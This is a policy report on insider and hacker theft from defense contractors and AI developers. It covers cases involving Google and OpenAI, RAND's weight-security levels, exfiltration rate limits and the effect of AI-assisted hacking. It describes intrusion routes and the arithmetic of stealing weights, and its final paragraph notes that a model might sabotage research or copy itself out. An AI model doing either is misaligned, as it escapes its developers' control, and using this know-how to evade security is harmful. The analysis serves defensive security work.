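Network intruders probably caused more incidents than insiders did. The margin is uncertain if each campaign counts as one incident, but large if each breached company counts separately.

**Volume:** Intruders took far more data, and no plausible correction to the published figures would reverse this.

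In the public record, the information insiders compromised was more sensitive than what network intruders took, mainly because of the Gowadia case. This judgment is less secure, because one undisclosed theft from a classified network could overturn it.

The evidence doesn't show whether insiders or network intruders helped foreign militaries more. The best-documented example of direct help to a foreign weapon is an insider's, Gowadia's work on the cruise missile. The submarine files that intruders stole could have been worth more to China, but nothing public shows how its navy used them.

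## How exposed are AI developers to the same methods?

AI developers have already lost confidential information to an employee and to an outsider who broke in over the network. The publicly known cases mainly involve data center designs, internal conversations and code, and few involve model weights. The stolen data was proprietary, and nobody has suggested that any of it was classified.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data center designs

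The case most like Chung's is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who had access to confidential designs for the data centers where the company trains and runs large AI models. From May 2022 until the following spring, he copied files about these designs to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors first said he had copied more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and at trial they presented more than 2,000 pages.

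San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* lists trade secrets covering Google's custom AI chips and network card, its systems built on graphics processors, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The list does not include model weights. Anyone using the designs would still have needed the chips and engineers able to assemble them, just as a state with stolen aircraft drawings still needs a factory.

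Ding planned to supply the engineering himself. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that in November of that year he circulated a document about Google's computing platform with the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his badge at Google so he would seem to be in the office.

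According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied the contents of Google's files into another format before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told a company investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material, but he didn't mention the first account. He resigned later that month, and Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The company searched his older network activity only after learning this, and found a year of uploads.

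By that time he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. He did this less than two weeks before he resigned, so it was after the investigator had questioned him. Google might have prevented the download by checking his full upload history when it first questioned him.

### A conviction that only partly survived

On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. His lawyers had argued that many of the documents were open to many of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Boeing's antenna papers had also qualified as trade secrets without being locked up, so wide access inside a company is not necessarily a defense.

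In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions. He ruled that a rational jury could not have concluded that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In late 2023, months after the uploads in question, Ding applied to a Chinese government talent program and wrote that his product would help China match international levels of computing power. Prosecutors had avoided this kind of timing problem in Chung's case by charging him with possession.

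The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The sentencing guidelines had suggested zero to six months, which is so low that the calculation must have included little or nothing for Google's loss. Chhabria thought that range too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property." The sentence was still only about a quarter of the 46 months that Gong received for taking sensor designs, even though Gong had pleaded guilty and Ding had gone to trial.

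Ding is pursuing an appeal, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, installed it about two days earlier. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

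Alfozan is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. The indictment of 27 October does not include theft of trade secrets or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character," according to Mint, and pointed out that prosecutors had not accused Alfozan of acting as a foreign agent.

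The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* reports that, according to the complaint, Alfozan was not authorized to use the room or attend meetings there. He allegedly used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of senior executives. Investigators also found questions about building, hiding and encrypting a recorder on a chatbot account in his wife's name. On 5 October, security staff found a second device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

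Even if the allegations are true, the recorder would have captured conversations and could not have copied model weights. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI made this preliminary statement within two weeks of the discovery.

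OpenAI found this recorder quickly, but it may have missed earlier recordings. In a 23 November filing, prosecutors said Alfozan's personal computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. Many included discussions of "what may be trade secrets," according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). He had apparently sorted the recordings by date, renamed them by topic and uploaded some to an online storage service. Like Chung's index of shuttle specifications, this alleged filing system suggests that Alfozan meant someone to use the material, but it does not identify a recipient.

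Prosecutors have pointed to Alfozan's Saudi contacts. Throughout 2025 and 2026, he exchanged messages with a member of the royal family who urged him to come home and join a Saudi AI project, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. He allegedly agreed, but said he would wait until his OpenAI stock vested. Agents arrested him three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh. These claims resemble the early stages of collecting information for a foreign patron, and Gu's letters to Chung also mixed friendship with appeals to help another country. But Gu asked Chung for specific technical information, and none of the published messages to Alfozan contains such a request. Alfozan's lawyer says he has "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government."

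In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device and trade secret material on his computer. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse replied that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and ordered his release on a $1 million bond. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and they were due to argue that request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial is scheduled for 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

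At least one technology company has employed a spy for a foreign government. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. He had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom rather than stealing technology.

### Outsiders who got in

Outsiders have broken into both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that a hacker got into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only company-wide Slack channels. Both accounts could be true if employees were discussing the model in those channels.

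In July 2026 three researchers from the security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI through a supplier. They used a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public discussion forum to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts, which let them read and suggest changes to the company's main code repository. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* cites people familiar with OpenAI's systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the repository holds the methods that make its models faster and more efficient but is not thought to contain weights. The researchers say they stopped when they realized how sensitive the data was. OpenAI said they had made only "limited reads" and that it had fixed the problem.

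The researchers were looking for flaws to report, as OpenAI invites outsiders to do, so this was not a theft. But a hostile group could have followed the same route. The researchers used Anthropic's models to write the attack, and CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that the whole job took under three days. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, estimated that the work would have taken him two to three months without the models. If he is right, they made it at least 20 times faster.

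In October, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had hacked Anthropic by exploiting weaknesses in business software the company used (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Cathedral claimed to have reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the data accessed included some business contact details and basic user account records. That confirms a break-in but not access to the Slack channels, and a security startup has an obvious interest in saying it hacked a well-known company.

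A Vox article that Lebanon24 summarized in Arabic covers both break-ins. In it, a former OpenAI researcher says intruders could learn a lot about how a company trains its models from internal messages, even if they never reach the weights.

Hacktron and Cathedral both got in through software made by another company. A defense contractor faces a similar problem when it sends drawings to a small supplier, but an AI developer's supplier may provide a way in even if it holds no secrets.

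### Who could see what inside OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had been warning leaders and the board about security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Staff complained mainly about wide internal access, which arose because most of the code sat in one repository. The company also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub. Three of the five people said that employees often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments for testing models, and that these changes were not always checked for security problems.

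OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that its main repository does not contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the five agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. According to one person familiar with the change, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. The complaints therefore describe OpenAI's past practices better than its current ones, but anyone who copied code or documents before the changes could still have them.

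A large, confusing collection of files used to offer some protection against theft. Su Bin's partners needed him to pick out the useful files from Boeing's. An AI agent can now do much of that sorting for an intruder or an employee. Alfozan allegedly used OpenAI's internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

Wide access also has benefits that a contractor on a classified program gives up. Researchers who can read each other's work may find mistakes or combine ideas, and an open culture helps companies recruit. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, explained it more harshly, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

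The companies warn their staff about spies. OpenAI's training includes a scenario in which a friendly parent at a playground turns out to be an agent asking about work, and employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments to companies, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." That is his opinion, and no public evidence supports the number.

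AI developers can lose know-how without any spying. Engineers change employers often, and a researcher who remembers which training method failed can save a new employer months of work. If Alfozan had flown to Riyadh and taken the job, he would have taken a year's experience of OpenAI with him. OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over claims that employees took confidential files to new jobs. A court can order the return of files like these, but not of what an engineer remembers.

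### Few known thefts of weights

The best-known losses of weights were leaks by people who had received copies legitimately. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. The next year the French developer Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. Both cases resemble a defense contractor losing a drawing through a supplier. It would be more serious if a foreign state secretly copied a leading company's newest model, but no such theft has been publicly confirmed.

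A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte. That fits on a portable drive and is less than twice what hackers took from a Navy submarine contractor in 2018. A thief also would not need someone like Su Bin to explain which weights matter.

Developers may have protected their weights much better than their documents and messages, and OpenAI's account of its repositories is consistent with this. Thefts may also have gone unnoticed, or companies and governments may have kept them secret. Outsiders might detect a stolen model if a rival sold access to it and its answers closely matched the original's, but they would have almost nothing to notice if an intelligence service ran it on its own computers for its own analysts.

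## Would cleared status protect model weights?

A facility clearance alone would do little to protect an AI developer's model weights, because it covers classified information and not the company's own property. The government could go further by treating the weights as controlled data (CUI or export-controlled technology), or by classifying them and requiring the company to keep them on isolated systems. Contractors have lost technology under rules similar to all three arrangements, so their experience gives some idea of how well each would protect weights.

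### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual standard for weight security. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, security firms and AI companies for the study. It sorts attackers into five categories by the resources behind each operation, defines a matching security level for each category (SL1 to SL5), and lists the measures a company would need at each level.

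| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encryption, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder, two independent layers of security |
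| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The categories describe operations rather than countries. A leading state can run more than 100 ordinary operations a year but gives top priority to only a handful. Su Bin's partners put the cost of a year's hacking at about $440,000. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5's attackers as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. So Boeing lost its C-17 files to a much weaker operation than the ones SL5 is meant to stop.

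When it announced the study, RAND (2024) gave an example of how much an attacker's resources matter. Experts estimated that, against a company with only basic (SL1) security, an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 percent chance.

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible." Thiergart and colleagues work with a nonprofit task force that wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Their draft mainly covers preparations that take years, such as designing buildings and chips. NIST (2026) put the draft on the agenda of a July workshop, alongside a RAND standard for SL3, so SL3, the middle of the scale, is still being worked out too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers have committed to protecting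 their weights against criminal groups and insiders, which corresponds to SL3. Others have made no public commitment.

### Clearing only the company

If the government cleared a developer for a classified project, the weights would remain proprietary data on commercial systems. The NISPOM would mainly cover the government's information and the people who handled it, so many engineers with access to the weights might never be vetted.

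Boeing held a clearance when Su's partners copied its C-17 files and when Chung took home shuttle papers, but the rules that came with the clearance did not cover the network or the printer involved. Judging by these cases, an AI developer would be about as secure after getting a clearance as it was before. If it had not already reached SL3, the clearance would not get it there.

Government work might make the weights a more attractive target. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that AI companies' work with government laboratories makes theft more consequential and sends sensitive data through organizations with uneven security. Testing carries a similar risk. According to The Decoder, developers give the Commerce Department's testing center versions of their models with weaker safety guardrails. If a test requires a copy of the weights outside the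 company, thieves could target that copy too.

Classified work could also create a confusing split between copies of the same model. If the Pentagon trained one copy on secret documents, that copy would probably be classified, while the developer's original would not be, even though it has most of the same abilities.

### Treating the weights as controlled data

A developer that trains a model with its own money does not create CUI, but one that trains a model for an agency under contract might. If it did, it would have to meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. RAND counts meeting those requirements as one of about 40 measures it adds at SL3, so a developer could comply fully with the CUI rules and still fall short of that level.

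Export controls can cover privately funded weights, as Anthropic found in June 2026. They govern who may receive a model and don't require any particular kind of server. Their main advantage is that, after a theft, prosecutors could charge the thief without proving that the weights had reached a foreign government or that he intended to help one. Ding's espionage convictions failed on that point. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the thief knew he was breaking the law.

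Su's case is again one of the closest contractor cases, since much of what his partners took was export-controlled. The others are those of Sun and Gong. Export rules did not stop the files from being taken in any of these cases, and they probably wouldn't stop weights from being taken either.

Better rules could close some of this gap. Just Security recommends that developers record employees' questions to internal models and the models' answers, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes a standard that starts with current best practice and gradually becomes strict enough that it could resist state hackers. Governments could then make meeting the standard a condition of contracts or export permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes first requiring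 companies to tell the government how they protect their weights, then tightening the requirements as models improve.

### Classifying the weights

To classify a private company's weights, the government would need either some ownership or control of them, perhaps through a contract, or a new law like the one for nuclear information. The company would then have to keep them on authorized computers under need-to-know rules.

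This arrangement would help most against network intruders, who are known to have taken mainly unclassified files. Insiders would remain a serious risk, as they were when Williams carried code out of an isolated network and Gowadia kept classified papers at home. Judging by these cases, isolating the weights would make an employee with access to them more valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because hackers could no longer steal them without inside help.

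Ordinary classified storage would probably provide about SL4 protection against hackers, and less against insiders if an employee could still plug in a drive. It would not reach SL5, where RAND adds 17 measures, only one of which is protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive Top Secret material. Thiergart and colleagues plan to start from the Pentagon's security standard for cloud systems that hold Secret information and add to it.

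The draft would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks each inside a single building. Shielded walls would block radio signals that could leak data. Two authorized people would have to be present at all times, and sensitive operations on the weights would need two people's approval. These two-person rules would have made it harder for Williams to copy code alone, but not for two people working together.

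A company could adopt all of this without classifying anything. The draft replaces "classified information" with "SL5-protected information" and has the company's own chief security officer approve the rooms. Isolation provides most of the protection, and it works the same whatever the legal status of the weights.

Vetting is harder to do privately, which is the best argument for some form of cleared status. Under the draft, employees fill in a questionnaire modeled on the government's clearance form, and investigators interview people who know the most trusted employees. But a company can't search government intelligence files. California law also requires employers who commission certain background reports to tell candidates what they are investigating and to let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these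 requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting may not be good enough for SL5, and that companies may need classified contracts or a new law to get the government's help.

### How weights differ from weapons data

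Contractors' experience may understate the harm from a stolen model, because one successful theft could transfer nearly all of the model's abilities. The C-17 files were only part of what China needed to build an aircraft. China still had to build factories and engines to use what it took, which is why Gilli and Gilli doubt that theft lets a country catch up quickly. A thief with a model's weights would need computers to run it and a description of its structure, but RAND thinks he might work out the structure from the weights themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that he could also remove the model's safeguards.

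On the other hand, a stolen model loses its value sooner than a stolen aircraft design. The C-17 was still worth copying almost two decades after its first flight. A rival that steals today's best model may have to steal again within a year or two to keep up.

Weights are also easier to guard in one important way. A contractor has to send drawings to its suppliers, but most people who use a model never need access to its weights. They can send it questions through software that returns only the answers, and the company can store the weights in a few places where it can watch them closely.

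Protecting the weights doesn't protect the know-how behind the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal the ideas developers use to build and train models, and an engineer could pass on some of those ideas in a short conversation. A researcher who left with such ideas would resemble Gowadia more than Gong. Classifying the ideas would at least make it a crime to reveal them after leaving, but it would also stop researchers from discussing them with most of their colleagues.

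### Slowing the data on its way out

A model with a trillion one-byte weights is roughly 15 times the size of the data Su's partners claimed to have stolen. The difference matters if a company limits how fast data can leave the room where it keeps the weights, for example by allowing only one connection out, at 1 megabit per second.

| What the thief wants | Size | Time to send it |
|---|---|---|
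| One drawing | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds |
| F-22 data linked to Su's group | 220 megabytes | 29 minutes |
| The hackers' claimed haul | 65 gigabytes | 6 days |
| A model with a trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days |

A limit like this would have done little to protect Boeing, because its engineers had to exchange large files with suppliers and even one stolen drawing could be useful. A tenth of a model's weights, however, is probably worth very little, so the thief has to continue undetected for months. He could shorten this to 46 days by storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte.

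Thiergart and colleagues want to build the limit into hardware, so that it still works if an intruder takes over the software and nobody detects the theft. They assume the model is much larger than the answers it has to send out. This assumption is reasonable for a model used only inside the company, but less so for one with millions of customers.

If 100,000 customers each receive 200 bytes of text a second at the same time, the service must send out 20 megabytes a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the weights in about 14 hours. If the company split the work among 1,000 groups of servers and limited each group separately, a thief who controlled only one group would need about 19 months. But a thief who took over the software that manages all the groups could still take the weights in about 14 hours.

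RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and badly disrupt legitimate work. Judging by the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different systems.

A limit on the network also wouldn't stop someone from carrying files out on a portable drive. Under the SL5 draft, staff would move large files between sites on encrypted drives, so the company would have to control those drives and their keys as carefully as the network.

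### Foreign staff, speed and customers

Critics worry most that classifying the weights would exclude foreign researchers. The government ordinarily grants clearances only to citizens, so many of these researchers would lose access to the most sensitive work. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so it isn't the share who would lose access. Export controls can allow foreign researchers access under a license, but each application covers one person, and no general exception covers Chinese nationals. Just Security argues that excluding foreign researchers would drive them to America's competitors.

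Citizenship is also a poor test of loyalty. Mak, Chung and Gowadia were all American citizens.

Supporters of tighter security can reply that few people need direct access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number to the low tens. At a company of 5,000, a limit of 50 people would be 1 percent of the staff. Other experts thought such a small number was unnecessary or impractical. For example, researchers who study how a model works internally may need to examine its weights in detail. The SL5 draft would have them do so inside the enclave.

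Work there would be slow. Staff could not write and run code interactively, because every program would need testing and approval first. Training one model across several sites might become impossible if staff had to carry the data between them on drives. RAND warned in a separate study of seven US security regimes that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep out small firms. FAS's *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* calls getting and keeping a facility clearance a major burden for companies new to defense work. The largest AI developers can afford a clearance more easily than startups can.

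Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the delay by letting researchers run most experiments outside the enclaves. They don't ask companies to adopt SL5 now, only to be ready to switch to it within six months if they decide they need it. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national program to develop the necessary hardware, software and buildings for the same reason. The preparations would be expensive even if nobody used them, but a company that waits for an emergency can't design a new chip in six months.

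Serving customers is the hardest problem. RAND concluded in 2024 that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The SL5 draft avoids this problem by keeping the protected network off the internet. It predicts that the best models will earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers' questions. If that is wrong, a developer that kept its best model offline would lose the income that pays for the next one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design that might solve this, in which SL5 buildings run finished models and use links that carry data in only one direction. The design's cost and speed in practice are still unknown.

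Other critics object to the government deciding who may use a model. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) reports that the government approved early customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one by one. It compares this with the 1990s, when officials treated strong encryption as a weapon and the student Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his program. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense institute RUSI, argues that such controls move decisions about access out of open politics and into national security.

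These objections apply more to controls on using a model than to protecting its weights. Bernstein wanted to publish his code, while developers of closed models want to keep their weights secret. The government could require a developer to store its weights more securely without choosing its customers. Export controls cover both the weights and the use of the model, which is why Anthropic had to cut off its users even though nobody had accused it of losing its weights.

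### When AI does the hacking

Most of the contractor thefts took place when people had to do the hacking themselves. One researcher estimates that AI models made the 2026 break-in at OpenAI at least 20 times faster. If that speedup is typical, a group could make about 20 attempts in the time it once needed for one. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, the group's chance of succeeding at least once in that time would rise from 1 percent to about 18 percent. The real increase could be smaller, because defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

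Faster hacking could also move attackers up RAND's scale. If AI made each hacker 20 times as productive, 50 people could do the work of the 1,000 in the SL5 draft. But they would still lack some strengths of a top-priority state operation, including a major intelligence service's recruits, years of preparation and ability to tamper with equipment before delivery.

The older record therefore probably understates the risk to weights on commercial networks, whether or not the law treats the weights as controlled data. Boeing's intruders reportedly went undiscovered for three years. Over an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second, a terabyte could leave in a little over two hours, so a company that took a week to notice would be too late to stop the theft.

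The record is a better guide to isolated systems than to connected ones, because a hacker sped up by AI still needs a way to reach an isolated system. He might get in through a supplier's equipment or with an employee's help, as spies did before AI.

Isolation also has to guard against the model itself, a threat that contractors never faced. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, which they treat as a form of insider threat. Their first draft has no measures specifically for it. The limit on outgoing data should still help, because it works the same way whether a person or a model is sending the weights.
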